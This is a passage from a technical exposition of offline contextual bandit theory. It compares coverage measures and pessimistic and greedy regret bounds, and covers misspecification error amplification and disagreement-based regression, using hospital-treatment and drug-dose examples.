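$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[w(x,\pi(x))\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{d}{cN}} .$$

For the proof, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi\big]}=\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\big(\Lambda^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_\pi\,\Lambda^{-1/2}\big)} .$$

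By assumption, each of the $d$ eigenvalues of the matrix in the trace is at most $1/(cN)$, so the trace is at most $d/(cN)$. Only nonzero eigenvalues contribute, so we can replace $d$ with the number of dimensions that the features of $\pi$ span.

The regret against $\pi$ is then at most $2\beta\sqrt{d/(cN)}$. With the ellipsoid's $\beta$, which grows like $\sqrt{d\log N}$, this bound is of order $d\sqrt{\log N/(cN)}$. If $\beta$ instead comes from a union bound over $K$ actions, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d\log K/(cN)}$. With $c=1/4$, the learner needs four times as much data as with $c=1$ to get the same bound on the average width.

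The factor $d$ in the width bound is sometimes exact. Suppose there are $d$ arms with separate features, the log contains each arm $N/d$ times, and the comparison policy picks an arm at random. Then $c=1$ and, when $\lambda$ is negligible, every width is $\sqrt{d/N}$.

When there is only one context and the policy always takes the same action, the largest possible $cN$ is $1/w^2$. In the three-action example, this is 100 for $A$, 4 for $B$ and 6.1 for $C$. Each figure includes the ridge constant of 1, so the log covers $C$ about as well as it would cover an action with its own feature and five records, even though nobody ever took $C$.

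One policy always has good coverage: the behaviour policy. Averaged over the log itself, the squared width is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w(x_i,a_i)^2=\frac1N\operatorname{tr}\big(\Lambda^{-1}(\Lambda-\lambda I)\big)\le\frac dN .$$

If future contexts are distributed like the recorded ones, the pessimistic policy is at most $2\beta\sqrt{d/N}$ worse than the rule that produced the data. Coverage assumptions matter when the pessimistic policy is compared with a policy better than that rule.

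These statements concern a particular log. To make predictions before seeing one, theorists use the behaviour policy's feature covariance $\Sigma_\mu$, the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the distribution that generates the records. For independent records, $\Lambda$ is close to $\lambda I+N\Sigma_\mu$ once $N is large enough. The $N$ required depends on how unusual a single record can be, as measured by $\phi^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi$. If this quantity never exceeds $\ell$, a matrix version of Bernstein's inequality, which *Pointwise or Pairwise* uses in its regression analysis, implies that $18\,\ell\log(d/\delta)$ records are enough for $\Lambda\succeq\tfrac12N\Sigma_\mu$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

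### Measures of coverage

Published guarantees state coverage in several ways. The density ratio compares how often the policy would make a choice with how often the log contains it:

$$D(\pi)=\max_x\frac{\rho(x)}{\mu(x,\pi(x))},$$

where $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability that a record has context $x$ and action $a$. Rashidinejad and colleagues write $C^*$ for the density ratio of the best policy. If the log's contexts follow $\rho$, a density ratio of 4 means that in every context, the behaviour policy takes the policy's action at least a quarter of the time.

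The inverse-propensity average, which *Pointwise or Pairwise* uses, replaces the maximum with a mean:

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{\mu(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose the behaviour policy takes the right action with probability 1/2 in 99% of contexts and with probability 1/1,000 in the remaining 1%. Then $D(\pi)$ is 1,000 but $C(\pi)$ is only about 12.

Neither measure uses the features. The feature-covariance ratio does:

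$$\kappa(\pi)=\sup_{u}\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_\mu u} .$$

*Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) calls this quantity the relative condition number. It equals $1/c$, apart from sampling error and the ridge term. In one-step linear problems, it coincides with the generalized concentrability described in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That notion of coverage requires the data to cover only the errors that functions in the model class can make.

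Finally, some papers assume a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\mu$. This requires data in every feature direction, even those a good policy doesn't use. If feature vectors have length at most 1, then $\kappa(\pi)\le1/\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_\mu)$ for every policy. The $d$ eigenvalues then sum to at most 1, so this bound is at least $d$.

For a single policy, a bound on the density ratio is the strongest of the first three requirements. It implies the same bound on $C(\pi)$, since a mean is no larger than a maximum, and on $\kappa(\pi)$, because the records in which the behaviour policy took $\pi$'s action contribute at least $\Sigma_\pi/D(\pi)$ to $\Sigma_\mu$. Neither $C(\pi)$ nor $\kappa(\pi)$ is always the larger. With one feature per context-action pair, $\kappa(\pi)$ equals $D(\pi)$ and is at least $C(\pi)$, but with shared features, $\kappa(\pi)$ can be finite when $C(\pi)$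 is infinite.

A still weaker condition, which is sufficient for the policy-level penalty, involves only the policy's average feature vector $\bar\phi(\pi)$. It bounds $\bar\phi(\pi)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\bar\phi(\pi)$, which is at most $C(\pi)$ and at most $\kappa(\pi)$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses a similar condition with $\Sigma_\mu^{-2}$ in place of $\Sigma_\mu^{-1}$, which is more demanding when features have length at most 1.

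The smallest eigenvalue does not fit into this order. A log that contains only the best action has a density ratio of 1 for the best policy, but its smallest eigenvalue is zero when $d\ge2$. Conversely, suppose the behaviour policy takes $A$ and $B$ equally often and never takes $C$. The smallest eigenvalue is then 1/2, and the density ratio of $C$ is infinite. But $\kappa$ is 2 for $C$, as it is for $A$ and $B$, because under the linear model the rewards of $A$ and $B$ determine the reward of $C$.

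This explains an apparent conflict in the literature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a finite density ratio as both necessary and sufficient for offline learning, but this applies to tabular problems, where one action's reward gives no information about another's. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that density ratios ignore the structure of the function class.

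Even in tabular problems, an infinite ratio may matter little. If the files have no record of the best treatment for one patient in a thousand, $D(\pi^*)$ is infinite. But a policy that gives those patients a well-recorded treatment, and otherwise agrees with $\pi^*$, is at most 0.001 worse when rewards lie between 0 and 1. That policy can serve as the comparison instead.

The original log has 99 records of $A$ and three of $B$. There is only one context, so the measures $C(\pi)$ and $D(\pi)$ are equal.

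| Policy | Density ratio $D$ | Feature ratio $\kappa$ | $1/\lambda_{\min}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $A$ | 1.03 | 1.03 | 34 |
| Always $B$ | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Always $C$ | infinite | 22 | 34 |

Papers also differ in whether they include the factor $d$ in the coverage measure. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) constructs one linear bandit in which a feature-based measure is about $d$ times the density ratio, and another in which the feature-based measure stays constant while the density ratio grows without limit. Anyone comparing two guarantees has to check how each defines coverage before comparing the coefficients.

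### Greedy and pessimistic bounds from the same prediction error

To determine how much pessimism reduces the coverage requirement, *Pointwise or Pairwise* compares the two rules when both use the same fitted model $\hat r$, which can come from any regression method.

Let $\Delta(x,a)$ be the error $\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)$ minus its average over the behaviour policy's actions in context $x$. Subtracting that average changes no choice. Suppose that the mean of $\Delta^2$ over the log's distribution is at most $\gamma^2$. For an action with probability $p=\mu(a\mid x)$, the centring gives

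$$\Delta(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\mathbf 1\{a'=a\}}{p}-1\right)\Delta(x,a')\right].$$

The factor in round brackets has mean square $1/p-1$, so by Cauchy–Schwarz,

$$|\Delta(x,a)|\le\sqrt{\frac1p-1}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\Delta(x,a')^2\big]} .$$

An action that the behaviour policy takes 1% of the time can thus have an error about ten times the typical error in that context. Averaging over contexts and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again bounds the error in the value of any fixed policy:

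$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[\Delta(x,\pi(x))]\big|\le\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi)-1} .$$

The pessimistic rule subtracts this amount from each policy's estimated value and chooses the policy with the highest result. The argument behind the central inequality then gives

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi_{\text{pess}})\le2\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1} .$$

The greedy rule's regret in a context is, as before, at most twice the largest error among the candidate actions, which here are those that some model in the class ranks first. This gives

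$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi_{\text{greedy}})\le2\gamma\sqrt{C_\infty-1},\qquad C_\infty=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\max_a\frac{1}{\mu(a\mid x)}\right],$$

with the maximum over the same actions.

Suppose every context has two actions, and the behaviour policy takes the better one 99% of the time. Then $C(\pi^*)$ is about 1.01 and $C_\infty$ is 100. With $\gamma=0.01$, the pessimistic bound is 0.002 and the greedy bound is 0.20. Both are upper bounds, so the greedy rule's actual regret may be smaller than 0.20.

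A learner who knows the behaviour probabilities can get a more informative greedy bound by keeping the errors at the best policy and at the chosen policy separate:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi_{\text{greedy}})\le\gamma\Big(\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1}+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi_{\text{greedy}})-1}\Big).$$

The second term can be computed once the policy is known. If it is small, the greedy rule happened to choose actions that the dataset covers well, and a penalty would add little to the guarantee.

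The pessimistic rule needs more information than the greedy one. Computing its penalty requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, the distribution of future contexts (or a sample from it) and an upper bound on $\gamma$. The bound on $\gamma$ is the hardest to obtain, because $\gamma$ includes any approximation error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* points out that a worst-case bound on that error may be too crude to be useful. The rule based on $w(x,a)$ needs no behaviour probabilities, but it relies on a linear reward and on the constants in $\beta$.

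Searching over policies is easier here than for the policy-level rules discussed earlier. Except in the degenerate case $C(\hat\pi)=1$, the chosen policy takes actions that maximise $\hat r(x,a)-\eta/\mu(a\mid x)$, with the same $\eta$ in every context. The learner can therefore try a range of values of $\eta$ and compare the resulting policies.

No learner can avoid the dependence on coverage in the worst case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* proves this with $d$ contexts in which one of two actions has probability $1/C$ in the log and is either slightly better or slightly worse than the other. Each rare action has so few records that a difference of order $\sqrt{Cd/N}$ is hard to detect. For rewards between 0 and 1, at least $Cd$ records and a correct model class, every learner has an expected regret of at least $\tfrac1{48}\sqrt{Cd/N}$ on some such problem. (With a misspecified model, coverage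 also multiplies the approximation error.)

### Rates by quality of the log

The bounds so far fall like $1/\sqrt N$. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that regret can fall faster when the log comes mostly from an expert. They study tabular problems and classify them by $C^*=D(\pi^*)$, which is 1 when every record contains the best action. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they find these rates:

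| Contexts | $C^*$ | Pessimistic rule (upper bound) | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 or more | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
| One | between 1 and 2 | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | exponentially small in $N$ |
| $S\ge2$ | 1 or more | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N}+S/N$ | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N}+S/N$ |

In the second row, the behaviour policy takes the best arm more than half the time, so the learner can ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent arm. With rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most

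$$\exp\!\left(-\frac N2\log\frac{(C^*)^2}{4(C^*-1)}\right).$$

For $C^*=1.5$ and 100 records, this is 0.003. When $C^*$ is above 2, the most frequent arm may be bad, and the method can fail completely.

A pessimistic learner can't get the best rate at both low and high $C^*$ with one penalty scale. As the scale grows, the learner gets closer to just choosing the most frequent arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that to get an exponential rate at $C^*=1.5$, the penalty must grow so quickly with $N$ that the learner loses the $1/\sqrt N$ rate on a problem with $C^*=6$.

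With two or more contexts, no learner can achieve the exponential rate, because some contexts may be too rare to appear in the log. The pessimistic rule then matches the lower bound for all values of $C^*$, without needing $C^*$ as an input. The term $S/N$ comes from contexts in which the best action was never recorded. With 50 contexts and 10,000 records, this term is 0.005, and the other term is 0.07 at $C^*=2$ and zero at $C^*=1$.

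The central inequality alone would give $\sqrt{SC^*/N}$, which does not improve to $S/N$ on expert data. It accounts for how wrong the estimates can be but not for how rarely the learner picks a wrong action. At least a fraction $1/C^*$ of the records contain the best action, so when $C^*$ is near 1, few records are left to support the others. (The $\ell_1$ complexity measure of Li and colleagues has the same limitation at $C^*=1$.)

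These rates describe how regret scales, but they don't predict how much regret a hospital should expect when it learns from its files. In the theorem for several contexts, the penalty is $\sqrt{2000\log(2SK/\delta)/N(x,a)}$, where $S$ is the number of contexts, $K$ is the number of actions, $N(x,a)$ is the number of records of action $a$ in context $x$, and $\delta=1/N$ for a log of $N$ records. With 50 contexts, 20 actions and 10,000 records, the penalty for a context-action pair exceeds 1, the whole range of rewards, unless that pair has at least about 33,600 records, more than three times as many as the entire log.

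### When the best action has poor coverage

The three-action example can also show the effect of poor coverage if the data stay the same but the true parameter is $(0.5,\,0.5)$. Then $A$ and $B$ are both worth 0.50 and $C$ is worth 0.70. The estimates are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.78, so every prediction error is at most 0.10, well within one width.

With $\beta=1$, the pessimistic learner still compares 0.400 for $A$ with 0.376 for $C$, so it picks $A$. Its regret is 0.20, which is within the bound of 0.81 against $C$.

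More data help only if they inform the second coordinate. If the estimates equal the true means and the dataset has 99 records of $A$, the learner switches to $C$ after four more records of $B$ or six records of $C$. Records of $B$ are more useful because they inform only the second coordinate, which is the one that makes $C$ uncertain.

A different algorithm would not solve the problem. Suppose the log contains only $A$, and the true parameter is either $(0.5,\,0.1)$ or $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The data have the same distribution in both cases. A learner that picks $C$ with probability $p$, and otherwise picks $A$, has a regret of $0.12p$ in the first case and $0.20(1-p)$ in the second. The larger of these is smallest at $p=0.625$, where both equal 0.075. No learner can guarantee a lower regret across the two cases, even with unlimited records of $A$.

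### Checking coverage in practice

The learner can compute the average width for any explicitly specified policy from the log's features and a sample of future contexts. A hospital can therefore check whether its records contain enough data for a comparison with a proposed treatment guideline before it fits a reward model. It can also estimate $\kappa(\pi)$ by replacing both covariances with sample averages. The eigenvector for the largest ratio shows which combination of features lacks data.

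Density ratios are harder to estimate for rare actions. If an action is absent from 10,000 independent records of a context, its probability could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 10,000. For a target policy that always takes that action, we therefore cannot tell from the log whether the density ratio is about 3,300 or infinite.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating density ratios or ridge leverage scores and deploying a new policy only if these estimates pass a threshold set in advance. A ridge leverage score is the squared width $w(x,a)^2$. If coverage is poor, Steier advises reporting intervals for policy values and waiting for more data.

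None of these checks gives the coverage of the best policy, because the learner doesn't know which policy is best. In the three-action log, $C^*$ is 1.03 if $A$ is best, 34 if $B$ is best and infinite if $C$ is best. A theorem that assumes $C^*\le1.1$ therefore assumes that the doctors nearly always chose the best action, and the action frequencies in the log cannot confirm that.

The learner can still bound its regret without knowing the best policy. If the penalty exceeds every prediction error, no action is worth more than $\hat r(x,a)+\beta w(x,a)$, and the learned policy is worth at least its penalised value. Therefore

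$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\max_a\big(\hat r(x,a)+\beta w(x,a)\big)\Big]-\hat V(\hat\pi) .$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, the bound is $1.18-0.40=0.78$. It becomes small only when the data cover every action that could still be the best. Actions that are clearly bad need few records, but a promising action with a large width keeps the bound high even if it later proves worthless.

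## When the reward is not linear in the features

The records of $A$ and $B$ determine the reward of $C$ only if the reward is linear in the features. In the earlier example, $A$ and $B$ were each worth 0.50 and $C$ only 0.20, but the pessimistic learner chose $C$ and lost 0.30, even with unlimited data on $A$ and $B$. To bound such losses, we need a measure of how far the reward is from linear.

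### Two measures of approximation error

The uniform error is the largest error, over all contexts and actions, of the best-fitting linear function. The average error is the root mean squared error under the distribution $\mu$ that generates the log:

$$\varepsilon=\min_\theta\max_{x,a}\big|r(x,a)-\phi(x,a)^\top\theta\big|,\qquad \varepsilon_2=\min_\theta\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mu}\Big[\big(r(x,a)-\phi(x,a)^\top\theta\big)^2\Big]} .$$

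In the example, $\varepsilon_2$ is zero because the weights $(0.5,\,0.5)$ fit both recorded actions exactly. The uniform error is 0.21, achieved by weights of about $(0.29,\,0.29)$, which are off by that amount for all three actions.

A small $\varepsilon$ therefore limits the model's error for every policy, while a small $\varepsilon_2$ limits it only for policies that the log covers. If $m(x,a)$ is the error of the function that attains $\varepsilon_2$ and $D(\pi)$ is the density ratio, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

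$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}|m(x,\pi(x))|\le\sqrt{D(\pi)}\;\varepsilon_2 .$$

For a policy that always takes $C$, the density ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. But $\varepsilon$ can be too strict. If the best model is wrong by 0.5 for one patient in 10,000 and exact for everyone else, $\varepsilon$ can be as large as 0.5, although $\varepsilon_2$ is at most 0.005.

Papers use different measures of the error, and some report $\varepsilon_2^2$ instead of $\varepsilon_2$. *Pointwise or Pairwise* reports the square, so an approximation error of 0.01 in that paper means a typical error of 0.1.

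### How ridge regression amplifies the error

Fix a parameter $\bar\theta$ that attains the uniform error, and let $m_i$ be its error on record $i$, so that $|m_i|\le\varepsilon$. Each recorded reward is now $\phi_i^\top\bar\theta+m_i+\eta_i$. Putting this into the ridge formula gives the noise and shrinkage terms from before, plus a new one:

$$\hat\theta-\bar\theta=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i\eta_i-\lambda\Lambda^{-1}\bar\theta+\Lambda^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i m_i .$$

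By Cauchy–Schwarz, the last term changes the prediction for an action by at most $w(x,a)\,\|\sum_i\phi_i m_i\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. To bound the norm, stack the recorded features as the rows of a matrix $F$ and the errors in a vector $m$. Then

$$\Big\|\sum_i\phi_i m_i\Big\|^2_{\Lambda^{-1}}=m^\top F(F^\top F+\lambda I)^{-1}F^\top m\le\|m\|^2\le N\varepsilon^2 .$$

The first inequality holds because the eigenvalues of the matrix between $m^\top$ and $m$ have the form $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, which is at most 1. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) proves the same bound for arbitrary sequences of vectors and errors. The extra bias is therefore at most $\varepsilon\sqrt N\,w(x,a)$.

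The factor $\sqrt N$ cancels the usual decrease of the width. If the log covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $c$, the average width is at most $\sqrt{d/(cN)}$, so the average bias is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt N\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d}{cN}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dc} .$$

More data of the same kind do not lower the bound below this level. Someone who could choose which actions to record could keep the amplification factor at about $\sqrt d$ for every action, but an offline learner has to use the existing log.

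The bound can be loose. For action $C$ in the original log, the prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded rewards, with weight 0.006 on each of the 99 records of $A$ and 0.2 on each of the three records of $B$. The worst bias is therefore $(99\times0.006+3\times0.2)\varepsilon\approx1.2\varepsilon$, while the formula gives $4.1\varepsilon$.

| Action | Bound on bias, $\varepsilon\sqrt N\,w$ | Worst possible bias | Worst total error from misspecification |
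|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.0\,\varepsilon$ | $0.99\,\varepsilon$ | $0.01\,\varepsilon$ |
| B | $5.1\,\varepsilon$ | $0.75\,\varepsilon$ | $0.25\,\varepsilon$ |
| C | $4.1\,\varepsilon$ | $1.2\,\varepsilon$ | $2.2\,\varepsilon$ |

The last column also includes the action's deviation from $\bar\theta$. This deviation and the bias nearly cancel for $A$, because the fit follows the recorded rewards of $A$, but they can add up for $C$.

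Other logs come closer to the bound. Suppose a clinic gives a tenth of the full dose of a drug in 99% of its records and the full dose in 1%. The only feature is the dose, so the model is a line through the origin. The true benefit is $\varepsilon$ above some such line at the low dose and $\varepsilon$ below it at the full dose, and no other line has a smaller uniform error. With unlimited data, least squares overestimates the slope by

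$$\frac{0.99\times0.1\,\varepsilon-0.01\times1\,\varepsilon}{0.99\times0.1^2+0.01\times1^2}=4.5\,\varepsilon,$$

so its prediction for the full dose is $5.5\,\varepsilon$ too high. Its root mean squared error on the log is only $0.78\,\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for the better line. Least squares accepts a large error on the rare dose to get a slightly better fit on the common one.

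According to Maran and Szepesvari (2025), in *Beyond Least Squares*, the quantity that governs this amplification is the Lebesgue constant, a classical notion from approximation theory. For least squares with unlimited data, it is

$$L=\max_{x,a}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',a')\sim\mu}\Big|\phi(x,a)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(x',a')\Big| ,$$

and the total prediction error is at most $(1+L)\,\varepsilon$. The constant is 5.5 in the dose example and 1.4 in the three-action problem. It depends only on the features and the data distribution, so a learner can estimate it without looking at the rewards.

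Adding features usually reduces $\varepsilon$ but also increases $d$. If $\varepsilon$ falls like $d^{-s}$, the product $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ goes to zero only if $s > 1/2$. *Finite Sample Bounds for Non-Parametric Regression* (2024) raises this problem for models built from sine and cosine waves. The average error of these models is of order $\sqrt{d/N}+\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ is not amplified, but the general bound on their largest error contains $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ and may never become informative.

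### Regret when the error is known and when it is not

Suppose the learner knows $\varepsilon$, or an upper bound on it. If $\beta w(x,a)$ covers the noise and shrinkage, the total prediction error is at most

$$\Gamma(x,a)=\big(\beta+\varepsilon\sqrt N\big)\,w(x,a)+\varepsilon .$$

The learner uses this $\Gamma$ as its penalty. The final $\varepsilon$ is the same for all actions and does not affect the choice. The central inequality then applies without any change, and for every comparison policy $\pi$,

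$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le2\big(\beta+\varepsilon\sqrt N\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[w(x,\pi(x))\big]+2\varepsilon\le2\beta\sqrt{\frac{d}{cN}}+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dc}+2\varepsilon .$$

Only the coverage of the comparison policy matters, as in the linear case.

Now suppose that the learner does not know $\varepsilon$ and subtracts only $\beta w(x,a)$. At the comparison policy, the index can be too low by $(2\beta+\varepsilon\sqrt N)\,w+\varepsilon$. At the learned policy, it can be too high by $\varepsilon\sqrt N\,w+\varepsilon$, because nothing in the penalty covers the bias. The regret identity gives

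$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le\big(2\beta+\varepsilon\sqrt N\big)\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[w(x,\pi(x))\big]+\varepsilon\sqrt N\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[w(x,\hat\pi(x))\big]+2\varepsilon .$$

The regret bound again depends on the width of the learned policy. The penalty still protects the learner from noise, but not from the model's bias where data is scarce. As the log grows, $\beta w$ shrinks to zero but the bias does not, so the pessimistic rule approaches the greedy rule.

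In the example where $C$ is worth 0.20, suppose the log grows without limit while the proportions of $A$ and $B$ stay at 99 to 3. A learner that subtracts the extra penalty $\varepsilon\sqrt N\,w$ with $\varepsilon=0.21$ has an index of 0.29 for $A$ and $-0.28$ for $C$, so it picks $A$ and has no regret. The bound on its regret against $A$ is 0.84. Without the extra penalty, the learner picks $C$ and has a regret of 0.30, and the bound is 1.6.

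The extra penalty can also make the learner choose a worse action. If the reward really is linear and $C$ is worth 0.70, a learner that assumes any $\varepsilon$ above 0.054 will choose $A$ however long the log becomes, and each time it will receive 0.20 less than it would from $C$. The learner cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, because $C$ does not appear in them.

Misspecification is mainly a problem for large logs. The bias term $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ is smaller than $\beta$ when $N$ is below $(\beta/\varepsilon)^2$, so doubling $\beta$ also covers the bias. With $\beta=5$, this threshold is 10,000 records for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 250,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

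### What no learner can avoid

Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang (2020) and Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) showed that replacing ridge regression with a better method cannot, in general, remove the factor $\sqrt d$. Both papers assume a small uniform error and a very large number of possible actions or states, and they allow the learner to experiment.

In the bandit version, there is one good action among many. In 1,000 dimensions, there are a million unit vectors whose inner products with one another are all between $-0.25$ and $0.25$. Suppose these are the features of a million actions, one with reward $\Delta$ and the rest with reward zero. A parameter equal to $\Delta$ times the good action's features predicts that action's reward exactly and every other reward to within $0.25\,\Delta$, so $\varepsilon$ is at most $0.25\,\Delta$. But when a learner tries an action and gets zero, it learns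 nothing about which of the remaining actions is good. If it tries actions one by one, it needs about half a million attempts on average to find the good one, and until then it loses at least $4\varepsilon$ per round.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) summarises the more general result that, for any $\zeta>0$, finding a policy within $d^{1/2-\zeta}\,\varepsilon$ of the best takes at least $\exp(d^{2\zeta})$ samples. The paper adds that the constructions extend to offline learning when coverage is measured through the features. An error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\kappa}$ is then unavoidable, where $\kappa$ is the feature ratio. For example, if an offline log leaves out the good action, the remaining actions can cover every feature direction even though all their rewards are zero.

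The lower bound that the previous section took from *Pointwise or Pairwise* also has a version for misspecified models, stated in terms of the average error. It drops realizability but keeps the other assumptions, and it requires a class of $2^d$ reward functions, $C\ge2$ and $\varepsilon_2^2\le1/(32C)$. Every learner then has an expected regret of at least

$$\frac1{48}\left(\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_2+\sqrt{\frac{Cd}{N}}\right)$$

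on some problem. The second term is the earlier bound. For the first, the proof adds contexts in which every function in the class rates the common and the rare action equally, although the rare one is actually better or worse by $\sqrt{2C}\,\varepsilon_2$. With $C=10$, $\varepsilon_2=0.03$ and 10,000 records, there are 387 such contexts. The difference between the actions is 0.13, and the rare action has on average 1.3 records per context, too few to tell which action is better.

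The number of these contexts grows with $N$, so the theorem does not rule out learning a fixed problem from unlimited data. The uniform error in the construction is $\sqrt{2C}\,\varepsilon_2$, the same size as the difference between the actions, so the theorem also leaves open whether a learner can avoid amplifying a given *uniform* error when the density ratio is finite.

### Disagreement-based regression

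Amortila and colleagues show that a learner can avoid amplifying the misspecification error. They first prove that ordinary least squares does amplify it. Even with unlimited data and only two candidate functions, its squared error under a new distribution can come arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2$, although the better candidate's squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Here $C$ is the largest ratio of the new distribution's density to the logged data's density.

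The dose example suggests a remedy. The least-squares line won because it was slightly better on the many low-dose records, where the two lines make almost the same predictions. If we compare the lines only where they clearly disagree, this advantage disappears. Disagreement-based regression does this for every pair of functions in a class $\mathcal F$:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\max_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf 1\big\{|f(x_i,a_i)-g(x_i,a_i)|\ge\tau\big\}\Big[(f(x_i,a_i)-r_i)^2-(g(x_i,a_i)-r_i)^2\Big] .$$

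With $\tau=3\varepsilon$, the comparison excludes the low-dose records, where the two lines differ by $0.45\,\varepsilon$, and keeps the full-dose records, where they differ by $4.5\,\varepsilon$. At the full dose, the least-squares line has a squared error of $30\,\varepsilon^2$ and the better line has $\varepsilon^2$, so the least-squares line loses the comparison.

The same reasoning works in general. Let $\bar f$ be a function in the class that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere. Wherever another function differs from $\bar f$ by at least $2\varepsilon$, it is at least $\varepsilon$ from the true reward, so $\bar f$ is at least as accurate. With enough data, $\bar f$ therefore fits at least as well as any other function on the records where the two disagree. Wherever a function is within $3\varepsilon$ of $\bar f$, its error is at most $4\varepsilon$.

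With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared error of $\hat f$ under any distribution with density ratio at most $C$ is at most

$$17\,\varepsilon^2+O\!\left(\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}\right) .$$

Suppose the learned policy is greedy with respect to $\hat f$, and $C$ bounds the density ratios of both this policy and the best policy. Adding the errors at the two policies then gives a regret of at most $8.2\,\varepsilon$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{C\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/N}$. The coverage constant $C$ appears only in the second term, which shrinks with more data.

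This is consistent with the example with a million actions, where the density ratio is a million or infinite. A bounded density ratio can prevent amplification, but feature coverage alone cannot. Disagreement-based regression gives no guarantee about $C$ for the log in which nobody took it.

The method is mainly of theoretical interest so far. The proof covers finite classes, so a linear model's parameters must be restricted to a finite grid. Amortila and colleagues also know of no efficient way to solve the optimisation. The threshold $\tau$ depends on $\varepsilon$, although a variant chooses $\tau$ from the data.

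A similar pairwise comparison of functions helps when the target is average absolute error. Squared loss can favour the worse function here too. Suppose one function is wrong by 1 in 1% of cases and exact otherwise, while another is wrong by 0.05 everywhere. The first has the lower average absolute error, 0.01 against 0.05, but the second has the lower squared error. Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, analyse an estimator that returns a function whose average absolute error is at most three times the smallest in the class, plus a term for noise. They prove that no method restricted to functions in the class can guarantee a factor below three. This error is averaged over the logged data, so bounding the error under a new policy still requires multiplying by a density ratio.

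### Regression on differences within a context

Some misspecification has nothing to do with the choice between actions. Suppose that the true reward is

$$r(x,a)=\phi(x,a)^\top\theta^*+b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is an arbitrary function of the context. A patient's general health, for example, may affect the outcome by the same amount under every treatment. The best action does not depend on $b$, but *Pointwise or Pairwise* shows that $b$ can still make ordinary regression prefer the wrong one.

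In its example, half the patients are mild cases and half are severe. Treatment 1 gives every patient a reward 1/8 higher than treatment 2 does, and mild cases have a reward 3/4 higher than severe ones under either treatment. Doctors give treatment 1 to a quarter of the mild cases and three quarters of the severe ones, and treatment 2 to the rest. The model has one feature per treatment and none for severity. The average recorded reward is then $1/8+1/4\times3/4=0.31$ for treatment 1 and $3/4\times3/4=0.56$ for treatment 2. The regression therefore selects treatment 2 for everyone, and more data does not correct this mistake. A penalty based on $w$ does not help, because both treatments are equally common and have nearly equal widths.

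The remedy is to regress differences between rewards in the same context, which removes $b(x)$. This requires at least two recorded actions per context. If context $x_i$ has recorded actions $a_{i,1},a_{i,2},\dots$, the learner minimises the sum of

$$\Big(\big[\phi(x_i,a_{i,j})-\phi(x_i,a_{i,k})\big]^\top\theta-\big[r_{i,j}-r_{i,k}\big]\Big)^2$$

over all pairs in each context. In the two-treatment example, rewards have no noise, so a single context with both treatments on record reveals the difference of 1/8. With two records per context and twenty contexts, the chance of having no such context is below one in 10,000. A hospital can seldom use this method, because a patient usually receives one treatment. It suits problems in which someone has scored several answers to the same question.

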